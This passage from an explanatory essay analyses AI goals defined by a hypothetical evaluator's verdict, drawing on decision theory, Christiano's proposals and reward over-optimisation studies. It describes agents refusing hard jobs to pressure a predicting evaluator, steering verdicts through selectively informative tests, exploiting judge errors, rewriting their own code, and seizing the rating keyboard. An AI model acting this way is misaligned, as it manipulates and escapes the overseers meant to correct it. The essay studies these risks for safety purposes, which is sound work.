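- Under functional decision theory, the agent maximises 𝔼(*V* | do(*D*(*x*) = *a*)), where *D*(*x*) is the output of its decision procedure after observing *x*. This changes everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

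The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and is empty otherwise. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, because it expects $990,000 from that choice and $11,000 from taking both. A causal reasoner takes both, because the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. A functional reasoner takes only the closed box, because the prediction depends on the same procedure that makes the choice.

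Evidential and functional reasoners can choose differently when a correlation doesn't involve prediction. In one hypothetical case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, since the lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure.

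Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, also accounts for logical dependence. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an updateless agent chooses a whole policy before considering its observations, then does what the policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Agents following the preferred version of functional decision theory also choose policies.

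*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that philosophers have debated for decades whether causal or evidential decision theory is right, without reaching a consensus. For a hypothetical verdict, however, the practical question is which kind of reasoning the agent uses, rational or not.

### An evaluator who predicts refusal

Suppose an evaluator wants a hard job done, but would rather have an easy one done than nothing. The agent can earn 1 point if its goal is the hard job and 10 points if it is the easy one. The evaluator chooses the easy goal if she predicts that the agent would refuse to work on the hard one. Otherwise she chooses the hard goal. Her prediction is correct with probability *p*, whatever the agent's policy.

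If the agent's policy is to refuse, she foresees this with probability *p*, in which case the agent earns 10. If she gets it wrong, she chooses the hard goal and the agent earns nothing. The policy's expected value is therefore 10*p*.

If the agent's policy is to comply, a correct prediction brings the hard goal and 1 point, and a mistaken one brings the easy goal and 10. The policy is worth

*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 10 = 10 − 9*p*.

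Refusing is better when 10*p* > 10 − 9*p*, which means *p* must exceed 10/19, or about 53%. If predictions are 90% accurate, refusing is worth 9 points and complying is worth 1.9. The threshold depends on the gap between the goals' values. If the hard goal were worth 9 points instead of 1, the evaluator would have to be right more than 10/11 of the time for refusing to be better.

An agent that chooses its policy in this way refuses to work even after learning that its goal is the hard one, even though working would then earn it a guaranteed point. It does so because an agent that would give in on hearing "hard" nearly always hears it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent as acting as if it can't tell whether it is really making the observation or is only part of someone's prediction.

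A causal reasoner takes the verdict as fixed. Let *q* be its probability that the evaluator has chosen the easy goal. Refusing is worth 10*q*, and complying is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*). The difference, 1 − *q*, is positive unless the agent is certain of the easy goal, so the agent complies. An accurate evaluator foresees this and usually gives it the hard goal.

An evidential reasoner's choice depends on when it acts. Suppose that before hearing the verdict, it can throw away tools that only the hard job needs, and that this is the refusal the evaluator tries to predict. Throwing the tools away would be good evidence that she had predicted it, so the expected rewards are again 10*p* for throwing them away and 10 − 9*p* for keeping them. The agent throws them away if *p* is above 10/19. Once it has heard that the goal is hard, its conduct is no longer evidence about the verdict. Working earns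 1 point and refusing earns 0, so it works.

| How the agent reasons | Before hearing the verdict, with *p* above 10/19 | After hearing that the goal is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Causally | Keeps the tools | Works |
| Evidentially | Throws the tools away | Works, if it still has the tools |
| By choosing a policy that respects logical dependence | Adopts a policy of refusal | Refuses |

An evidential agent therefore has reason to restrict its later choices in advance. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a related version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent that saw the million dollars in the second box would take both boxes. The predictor would know this and leave the second box empty, so the agent would pay to be blindfolded before it could see the contents.

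None of these agents deceives the evaluator, and in the cases where an agent benefits, her prediction is correct. She gives a verdict that is worse from her own point of view because she responds sensibly to that prediction.

### An evaluator who does not model the agent

The 2012 reply amounts to making the evaluator choose without any forecast of the agent. Refusing then doesn't affect the goal, so a functional reasoner complies to get the extra point.

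Ignorance can even put the evaluator in a stronger position. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person, who can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Its better predictions leave it with the smaller amount, because it adapts to the person's choice, which stays fixed whatever the agent writes.

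Keeping the evaluator ignorant enough is difficult, because even a very rough model of the agent may restore the incentive. Let *r* be the probability that she predicts refusal when the agent would refuse, and *w* the probability that she wrongly predicts it when the agent would comply. Refusing has an expected value of 10*r*, and complying has an expected value of 10*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 9*w*. If she never wrongly predicts refusal, *w* is 0, and refusing is better whenever she correctly predicts more than one refusal in ten.

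An evaluator who is right only by chance gives the agent no reason to refuse; that requires a difference between *r* and *w*. If the evaluator predicts refusal 53% of the time for every agent, it is right about refusers 53% of the time, but refusing is worth 5.3 and complying about 5.8. Measures of similarity between AI systems also need to account for chance. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, scores similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Two random policies would agree about 34.1% of the time, so some agreement is expected even without any dependence between the models.

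There is no test for logical dependence as simple as the path test. *Functional Decision Theory* takes the diagram of dependences as given and calls deriving it from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the field. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even recognising two copies of the same algorithm is hard if one is disguised or written in another programming language. An evaluator's loose impressions of how AI systems tend to behave would be even harder to classify.

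One could instead search for mathematical proofs of what follows if the agent's program gives a certain output. This fails when the program provably gives a different output, because a false premise implies everything. For example, if a program always outputs "low", one can prove that any result would follow if it output "high".

An ignorant evaluator may not be enough if the agent reasons evidentially. Suppose owners who would choose the easy goal also tend to build agents that dawdle. An evidential agent that is unsure of its own character could then treat its dawdling as welcome evidence that its owner would choose the easy goal, even though the owner never thought about the agent. This has the same structure as the smoking problem. Ellery Eells argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge usually avoids such reasoning because it already knows what its action would otherwise reveal.

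### An evaluator who ignores threats

The evaluator could also predict the agent perfectly and still choose the hard goal. If the agent expects this, refusing is worth 0 and complying is worth 1, so even a policy-choosing agent complies.

The human giving the verdict would need a way to tell a threat from ordinary information. If the agent really can't do the hard job, she ought to choose the easy one. But if she makes allowances for inability and not for refusal, an agent willing to throw away its tools can make itself unable to do the hard job. She would have to ask why the tools are missing, and ignore their absence only if the agent got rid of them to influence her.

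Nobody has turned this distinction into a general rule. The post *an argument against indirect normativity* raises a blackmail objection to Christiano's proposal. In the discussion under it, one participant says that nobody yet knows how to describe an equilibrium without blackmail. Another doubts that there is a clear difference between blackmail and bargaining, and suspects that people say "blackmail" when a stronger opponent has driven an unfair bargain. On this view, the simulated researchers should learn to bargain well, and avoid bargaining with strong opponents until they can.

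That participant also argued that the researchers could notice any problem we can notice now, and would have longer to work on it. This is a fair point if they begin cautiously. It is less reassuring if they start reasoning about the agent before they see the danger, because from then on their verdict may depend on the agent's policy, even if the agent never contacts them.

### An agent that reasons only about causes

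In the example, a causal reasoner complies whether or not the evaluator can predict it. A designer might therefore build an agent that reasons only about causes. The usual objection is that such an agent may replace its own decision theory.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that will play a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player always gets more by defecting if the other's choice is held fixed. A causal reasoner therefore defects against its copy. If it can rewrite itself before it is copied, however, it turns itself into an agent that cooperates, because this causes the copy to cooperate too. After it is copied, it no longer has this reason to rewrite itself, because doing so would not affect the copy.

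So it matters when the evaluator's information was collected. Suppose she will predict the agent's behavior from its current code. If the agent rewrote itself to refuse hard goals, it would change her prediction and, at 90% accuracy, raise its expected reward from 1.9 to 9. This is an ordinary causal incentive, and a diagram that included the code would show it. But if she uses a copy of the code that the designer saved before switching the agent on, rewriting can't affect her prediction, and a causal agent has nothing to gain by it.

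Soares and Fallenstein regard this failure to account for old predictions as a serious flaw. In their example, a researcher has an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. An agent that would rewrite itself to refuse would never face the demand, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code. A causal agent doesn't take this connection into account, so it leaves itself unchanged and pays. It might even spend up to $49 million to avoid being changed.

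The designer thus gets an agent that won't put pressure on a hypothetical evaluator but that outsiders can exploit. The agent also still has an incentive to change itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent would rewrite itself to respond differently to predictions people make from then on, but would treat earlier ones as before. In theory this leaves an old hypothetical verdict safe. An agent that made a cruder change, such as adopting the rule "never give in to anyone who can predict me", might start refusing its evaluator as well.

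Christiano's post *Indirect decision theory* suggests leaving the choice of decision theory to the evaluator. The agent would be approval-directed, so the designer would not need to define in advance what would happen "if" the agent acted. The evaluator would settle that while judging. She would need to be only as wise as the agent, since it can't act on consequences it doesn't foresee.

An evaluator who disapproves of pressure could give refusal a low rating. But her ratings might also respond to a prediction that the agent will ignore demanding ratings, and then the problem returns. Christiano also concedes that a capable system may need to pursue goals internally, and considers this the best reason to study decision theory now. Soares and Fallenstein add that people would have to trust the system to work out which decision theory they would have wanted before it had that theory.

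### An agent that thinks it is simulated

An agent whose goal refers to a very long computation can't simply run it, so it has to reason about the result, for instance by studying the people who wrote the program and predicting what one of them would say. This requires initial probabilities about the kind of world it is in. A well-known theoretical choice is the Solomonoff prior. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, this prior assigns a probability to any string of symbols by considering all the programs that could produce it, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions.

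The 2012 discussion raised the possibility that an agent reasoning this way would conclude that it was living in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives. It might then draw quite different conclusions about its goal. A defender of Christiano's proposal expected a properly formulated updateless theory to avoid this problem, and thought that if it didn't, AI designers would have to deal with the problem anyway.

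*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* gives the example of an oracle that honestly predicts observations. People in a dispute with an alien civilisation ask it whether their president will approve of their choice ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. War would turn out well by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle at such a moment take few resources to run, so it is probably in one. It concludes that the simulators probably share the aliens' values, and that they would show it an approving president only if it advised giving in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, and people in the real world act on the prediction.

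The simulators affect the oracle's answer because the oracle reasons about what they would do, without needing to observe them. This can happen without anyone interfering with the real president.

The post's main reply is that the people asked for a probability when they cared about expected value. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for each real one. In the real world, the president would approve of war with 90% probability and of giving in with 30% probability. In the simulations, the president always approves of giving in and never approves of war. The overall probability of approval is about 0.1% for war and 99.9% for giving in.

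If each case is weighted by its stakes, with a million points for the real decision and one point for each simulated one, war scores 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and giving in scores 0.3 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 301,000. The oracle can then give the advice that suits the real world while still believing that it is almost certainly in a simulation.

This reply works if the agent already knows what is at stake. An agent that is still learning its goal from a hypothetical verdict does not yet know this, and critics argue that simulators would target this stage by feeding the agent false evidence about what people want. A designer could tell the agent to disregard every world in which it is simulated, but it is unclear how to specify those worlds formally. The rule would also have to exempt the simulated evaluator, because the agent's goal depends on what she says.

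## Which hypothetical evaluator: idealised judges and the conditional fallacy

"What the owner would say" is undefined until a designer specifies when she says it, what she knows and how long she has thought. An owner who has just walked into a muddy hall may write "rooms" on the sheet, and the same owner may write "books" after an evening reading a novel. Most conditions that would make her wiser would also change her in other ways, so every choice has a drawback.

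### A mind, an environment and a number

Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal through someone's idealised judgement is indirect normativity. The designer describes how to tell what is good, as *Approval directed agents* explains, and leaves the answer to the judge. Christiano intended his 2012 version to be exact enough to write down as a program. It has three parts:

- a mathematical model of one person's mind, which is the simplest model that fits a record of what the person saw and how they responded, perhaps with brain scans;
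- an environment in which the modelled person can reflect for as long as she likes, with unlimited computing power;
- an output, which is a number that the agent tries to make as high as possible.

The modelled person could make the number depend on what the agent does. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano said this would let her control the agent in detail, for instance by getting it to replace itself with a different kind of agent.

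*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but hard to calculate. The agent would have to estimate the output from what it knows about people, and one participant in the 2012 discussion doubted that it could. If the designer replaced the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the scans but cannot be used to reconstruct them, the definition would still refer to the same person, but the agent could no longer learn anything about her from it. Christiano hoped that an agent as clever as its designers would understand roughly what the definition was for, and would watch people or ask them.

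The 2023 essay also objects that the technical choices conceal ethical ones. A hungry person reasons badly and is less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But someone who can't feel hunger may lack sympathy for those who do. The designer must also decide how long to run the simulation, and few people have useful intuitions about that. How much these choices matter depends on whether different settings would lead to different verdicts. The essay suggests that they probably would, but allows that the person's moral views might settle in the long run.

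In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later described the first part, modelling a person in a box, as mostly superseded. He thought the second idea, which he called explicit extrapolation, was more important. It finds what someone would conclude on reflection by working out what they would actually do in a favourable environment.

### What long reflection does to the evaluator

A favourable environment may not stay favourable for centuries. One critic in the 2012 discussion imagined kidnapping someone and shutting them in a box for life to decide a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The prisoner might become mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a perfect simulation of the prisoner would do the same.

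Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. But he also expected her to notice soon that her computers were impossibly powerful and conclude that she was in a hypothetical situation. He said his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he were in her place. She might then set the number to favour people like herself over the people whom the agent can affect.

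Others pointed out that the pleasant surroundings also create dangers. Her early decisions about her environment would influence later ones, so a small difference at the start could lead to a very different verdict. She might create attractive companions and put off the question indefinitely. She would also have to organise a society of simulated people and keep their values from drifting, though her own might drift too.

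None of these changes is a flaw in the simulation. The more faithful the model, the more reliably it would reproduce them.

For approval-directed agents, Christiano therefore prefers to ask what the evaluator would say under short, ordinary conditions, such as after a few hours at her desk. Her values and beliefs would stay close to her current ones, and the agent could predict her answer more easily. Asking her about actions also helps. According to *Indirect decision theory*, actions are "close to home", whereas judging a whole possible world might take so much thought that we would become very different people.

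But a few hours may be too short. An owner can decide in an afternoon which room to clean first, but perhaps not whether an alien form of life has moral value. Christiano and colleagues think the second question could require concepts people don't yet have.

### Long reflection in short steps

An appendix to "Eliciting latent knowledge" tries to get the benefits of long reflection from a chain of ordinary days.

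1. The AI considers possible futures, each with a slightly different version of the user tomorrow. The user picks the version whose judgement she most trusts, or someone else if she prefers.
2. She compares them only on what happens over the next 24 hours. If one version of her missed a meal and another didn't, she would probably pick the one who ate.
3. The AI predicts whom her chosen delegate would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
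4. It chooses its present action according to how much the last delegate would like it.

Each delegate understands a little more than the one before, so later delegates can judge matters that today's user can't.

Christiano changed the definition because he was unsure whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about the abstract 2012 formula, and because he worried that the people in it were so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new delegates live in the ordinary world. Ideally they would see no sign that they were helping to define a goal, so they would have no reason to think of themselves as hypothetical.

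Small errors can still build up. Suppose each day's delegation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, and later delegates never correct a mistake. The chain has about a 69% chance of lasting a year without an error and a 3% chance of lasting ten. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already take this risk, because what a person does each day shapes who that person is the next. This is a fair comparison with life before AI, but they don't claim that either process ends well.

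A delegate may also have a reason to lie. If she says the AI made a bad decision in her past, the AI may avoid that decision, and then she will never exist. Christiano acknowledges that people who like their lives might not report such mistakes, and he is not sure how to handle this.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers have also used hypothetical judges to explain what makes something right or good. Under Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952), roughly, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal.

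Peter Railton (1986) applied a similar idea to a single person's good. On his view, a person's good consists in what she would want herself to want, or to pursue, if she considered her present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Michael Smith defended another ideal adviser theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994), holding that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do.

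David Sobel (1994) doubted that anyone could have the information such an adviser needs. To compare lives, she must know what each is like to live, but some lives depend on ignorance of the others. She can't know what it is like to be an Amish person unaware of other ways of living while she remembers them. If she lives each life in turn and forgets it, she must recall them all at the end, and it is unclear whether she would then be fit to judge. Sobel also worried that she might regard her ordinary self as we would regard ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead.

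Connie Rosati (1995) argued that acquiring as much information as an idealised judge has would change a person profoundly. The original person could then reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should have any authority.

Joe Carlsmith illustrates the worry in *On the limits of idealized values* by imagining a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who shows him an ideal world full of tiny machines that bounce light between mirrors. "Galaxy Joe" says that this is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Joe can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

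There may also be many such successors. Reading the same books in a different order may leave a person with different values. Carlsmith considers two ways of choosing among the successors. One is to use the person's present attitudes, but these may conflict or be mistaken. The other is to use the attitudes of an idealised self, but that requires already knowing which idealisation to use. It isn't enough for the resulting person to endorse the process, since successful brainwashing could also produce that endorsement.

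Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over people unless they choose to give it some. This is a serious problem for a theory of what value is, but an agent's designer only needs an evaluator that people would rather defer to than the available alternatives. Choosing that evaluator is still an ethical decision, and people who disagree about it will want different evaluators.

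### The conditional fallacy

Some hypothetical judges fail for a more specific reason, which the philosopher Robert Shope described in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Some definitions make the truth of a statement *p* depend on a conditional of the form "if *a* were to happen, *b* would happen". Such a definition goes wrong if, in some situation it covers, *a* would change what the conditional was meant to measure. The conditional fallacy is the mistake of overlooking this possibility.

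The philosopher Mark Schroeder's example of a surprise party shows how it happens. Nate hates parties, except surprise parties in his honour. His friends have secretly arranged one in the next room, so he has a reason to go in. Suppose we define "Nate has a reason to go in" as "Nate would want to go in if he knew all the facts". If he did, he would know about the party and it would not surprise him, so he wouldn't want to go in. The definition therefore wrongly implies that he has no reason to go in.

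Robertson discusses such "finkish" cases, in which a reason disappears once the person knows about it. The fallacy can arise outside ethics too. *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy* examines the view that a statement is true if a suitably informed, rational enquirer would believe it. Critics say this view implies that a rational enquirer must exist. No such enquirer could correctly believe "there are no rational enquirers", so that statement could never be true under this definition.

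The standard repair separates the person who judges from the person whose situation is being judged. An informed Nate would not want to go in himself, but he would want the Nate who knows nothing about the party to go in. Railton's formula has this structure, because it is based on what the informed person would want his actual self to pursue. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* reports that Sobel thought this kind of change would avoid the problem.

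*Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson, 1997) distinguishes the two versions. On the example model, people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. On the advice model, they have reason to do what their rational selves would advise them to do.

Johnson objects that the advice model loses the connection between a person's reasons and their motivation, which it was supposed to explain. He argues that restoring the connection turns the advice model back into the example model. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that it can supply only reasons connected with their motivation. This dispute matters less for an artificial agent, because a designer wants a good verdict and doesn't need it to explain what would motivate the owner.

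Sobel's worry about the adviser's attitude is more relevant. An adviser who looks down on her ordinary self may give bad advice, so the designer has to specify that the adviser wants that self to do well. But "doing well" is part of what the theory was meant to define. The adviser also has to know what situation her ordinary self is in.

### An owner who never had the agent

The condition "if nobody had switched the agent on" can lead to the same fallacy, because removing the agent can change which job needs doing. Suppose that without the agent, the owner would have hired a cleaner. Her rooms would then be clean and her books still in heaps, so she would write "books". In the actual world she hired nobody, because she was relying on the agent, and the rooms are filthy.

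A designer can apply the standard repair for the conditional fallacy by asking what a hypothetical owner who has no agent would want the agent to do in the actual house. This makes her an adviser, so somebody has to tell her about the actual house.

Even if the agent is absent, someone else may have manipulated the evaluator. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues don't treat the default situation as trustworthy. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips makes a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a person who saw it devotes their time to making paperclips. The person can look back over those years without noticing anything wrong.

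They suggest comparing many versions of the person who saw different advertisements, all equally acceptable to the person beforehand. If almost every version thinks paperclips are a poor use of a life, the AI should discount the one that disagrees.

This comparison can also fail. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, the versions who breathe ordinary air would be outnumbered, and the comparison would favour the mad ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions similar to those people are adapted to. An owner without an agent may live in such conditions, but the designer has to check.

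### The dilemma of the uninformed evaluator

Even an unmanipulated adviser faces a difficulty about evidence. One can set it out in five premises.

1. A verdict is a good guide only if the evaluator knows the important facts that bear on it.
2. Some of those facts come to light, or come about, only because of what the agent does after someone switches it on.
3. If the stated conditions exclude everything that depends on the agent, the evaluator won't know these facts, and her verdict may be out of date.
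4. If the conditions include them, what the agent does affects what she knows.
5. If the agent affects what she knows, it can change her expected verdict.

It follows that her verdict may be out of date or that the agent may be able to rig it.

The fifth premise may still hold if the agent is honest. Honest reports can't shift a rational owner's average confidence, but the owner's verdict is a choice, which can change when confidence crosses a threshold.

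Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that her old wallpaper is washable. She will choose "rooms" if she is at least 50% confident that it is, and "books" otherwise. The agent earns 8 points for cleaning the rooms, whatever happens to the wallpaper, and 5 for cataloguing the books. It can run either an accurate test of the wallpaper or a lenient one that passes all washable paper and three-sevenths of the rest. The agent tells her exactly how the test works and what the result was.

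| What the agent does | Chance that she chooses "rooms" | Agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no test | 0 | 5 |
| Runs the accurate test | 30% | 5.9 |
| Runs the lenient test | 60% | 6.8 |

The wallpaper passes the lenient test with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. If it passes, she is 0.3/0.6 = 50% confident that it is washable, which is just enough for her to choose "rooms". If it fails, she knows that it isn't washable. Her confidence still averages 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, as it must, but she chooses "rooms" twice as often as she would after the accurate test. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The agent gained by choosing the less informative test, even though it told her nothing false and she reasoned perfectly.

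### Ways out of the dilemma

The designer can avoid this problem by specifying an owner who knows whether the wallpaper is washable, instead of one who relies on the agent's findings. Whether it is washable was settled before anyone switched the agent on, so she would choose "rooms" with probability 30% whichever test the agent runs. The tests then only help the agent predict her verdict, so the accurate test is more useful.

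This defeats the fourth premise for facts that were already settled, but not for facts that the agent brings about, such as the scratches its wheels make on the floor. The designer must also still decide which facts to give her. A short list may leave out something important, while giving her all the facts leads back towards the Galaxy Joe problem.

The owner could instead write a rule in advance: "Clean the rooms, but if your wheels scratch the floor, catalogue the books." The agent can't influence how she writes the rule, but it can influence which part applies. If cataloguing earned more reward than cleaning, the agent would have a reason to scratch the floor. The rule also covers only the possibilities she thinks of.

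Christiano and colleagues propose keeping the evaluator separate from the people in the world she judges. Someone in one possible future would evaluate a different possible future by asking the AI what happens there. She could then take the scratches into account, and the AI would gain nothing by making the people who live with them easier to please.

Her information still comes from the AI, so this works only if its answers are truthful. Choosing the questions herself would partly protect her from a misleading selection of tests. But the AI also chooses which futures to pursue, and it may find one that she overrates. Christiano and colleagues also mention that she may not share the preferences of anyone in the world she is judging.

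A designer could also accept a slightly outdated verdict and renew it often. For example, the agent could use the verdict the owner would give if it had stopped working last night. The owner would then know about every scratch up to yesterday, but an agent that plans more than a day ahead would again have a reason to influence her.

For a household robot, a combination of these measures may be good enough. Most of what its owner needs to know was true before the robot arrived, and a day-old verdict will rarely do much harm. But an agent that transforms an economy would create many of the facts that matter, and a verdict from a world without it could soon be badly out of date.

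## How the answer changes with the agent's capability

The proof that an agent can't shift a hypothetical verdict doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. If the agent puts the chance of approval under the default policy at 69%, that figure stays the same whether the agent can think of one bribe or a million. The theorem behind erasure events doesn't depend on capability either.

A more capable agent can break the assumptions of these theorems, and can do more harm by routes they don't cover. For instance, an oracle that learns to predict the coin toss can predict which of its answers will never be scored.

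### Predicting the evaluator

In his Arbital post on the human in the counterfactual loop, Christiano compares weak and strong predictors of human judgement. A system with a weak predictor may do things a human overseer would have stopped, because it fails to foresee the objection. These are honest mistakes, since the system is aiming at what the person would say. They become rare with a strong predictor, and a real overseer would also have allowed most of the failures that remain.

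Christiano suggests comparing a predictor with a person. People record the circumstances of a decision, think about it at length, and check whether the system or a human better predicted their conclusion. Even a weak predictor might do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. He expects predictors to be good enough by the time AI reaches roughly human level, because the task doesn't require superhuman ability. That seems right if the evaluator thinks for an afternoon, but less so if the reflection lasts for centuries.

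The danger from honest mistakes therefore falls steadily as prediction improves, but the evaluator's own mistakes remain. In the earlier example, an agent chose among a million plans, and each plan's true value and the evaluator's error in scoring it both had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the agent now has to predict the scores, and its predictions contain an independent, normally distributed error.

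| Standard deviation of the agent's prediction error | True value of the chosen plan | Evaluator's error about it | Agent's prediction error about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 7.94 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0 |

Better prediction leads to a better plan, but the evaluator's error grows by the same amount, because the agent now follows her mistakes as closely as her good judgement. An agent that ignored her scores and estimated true values perfectly would choose a plan worth 4.86.

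### Searching many options

An agent that searches more widely finds more plans that the evaluator overrates. If her large errors are rare, this danger rises steadily, but the plans still improve. If large errors are common, a wide search can end with a plan hardly better than a random one.

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano says that if an agent turns out cleverer than its overseer expected, the only problem is that it can't use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans, which people can fix by trial and error. This may be true of the design he prefers, in which the overseer must also approve each step of the search. But an agent that simply maximises the rating can use its spare intelligence to find plans that only look excellent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical terms. A reward model can be accurate on average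 and still mislead, because optimisation concentrates on the outputs the model overrates.

Automated judges predictably overrate some outputs. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one surface feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of the pairs. Length correlated at −0.09 with people's preferences in the training data, but at 0.67 with the trained models' preferences. Further training on examples that penalised these features reduced the disagreement only to 32.5%.

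A system can find and exploit errors like these by trial and error, without understanding its judge, so this danger begins at a low level of ability.

### Reaching the machinery

Tampering becomes possible only when the agent gains access to the computer that simulates the evaluator. That access is dangerous only if the agent's goal is a high printed score rather than the evaluator's approval, but tests run before then can't show which goal it has.

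Christiano makes a related point about an agent, Arthur, that learns what "approval" means from ratings that its overseer, Hugh, types in. If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually works out that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will enter later. Christiano argues that Arthur still won't try to manipulate those entries, because it doesn't consider how each action would change them. It predicts the ratings once, given what it expects itself to do, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

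However, this allows a self-confirming prediction. If Arthur expected to take over the keyboard and give that action the highest rating, it would take over the keyboard and its prediction would come true. Christiano would not use this method where the stakes are high.

He also observes that a flexible system that wanted to remove people from the loop would have many opportunities. Designers must either make this impossible or, more realistically, ensure that the system has no motive to do it. Making it impossible gets harder as the system becomes more capable, so designers must rely more on the system having no motive.

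### Reasoning about being predicted

An agent may treat its choice as bearing on other people's predictions. It then gains by refusing a hard job only if the evaluator can predict it well enough. This danger therefore also has a threshold, but the threshold depends on the evaluator's ability as well as the agent's.

A more capable agent is more likely to reason in this way, but an ordinary person may also find it harder to predict. The danger could then fall as the agent becomes more capable than its evaluator. It might return if the designer gives the hypothetical evaluator powerful computers and centuries to think.

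Present systems show a simpler, related ability to recognise when they are being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report for Google's model of that name, the blogger thezvi describes the model as much more aware of being tested, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Such awareness would matter for erasure events, which work only if the system can't tell which episodes will be scored.

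### Early measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers can measure the effects of search by training a system against a fixed automated judge. This judge is a reasonable stand-in for a hypothetical evaluator because the system can choose what the judge sees but can't alter the judge.

The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the imitations and tracked the score from the original, which they treated as the true score.

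One method of optimisation was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the imitation liked best. The true score then followed the formula

*R* = *d* · (α − β*d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from where they started. The score rises until *d* reaches α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value when *d* reaches α/β. With reinforcement learning, the formula was *d* · (α − β ln *d*). Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

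Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the system could optimise further before the true score fell. The size of the optimised system made surprisingly little difference. A system with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the imitation's score and the true score was also nearly the same for both.

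Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They thought the pattern might break down once systems could. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that takes into account how much preference data the judge learned from. When a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's results.

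### Stronger judges and stronger policies

More recent experiments use language models as judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems in 12 pairings with different judges. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) over 150 training steps with judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The last column shows how much of its original ability to reject wrong answers each judge had lost late in training, as a share of that ability.

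| Size of the judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Ability to reject wrong answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |

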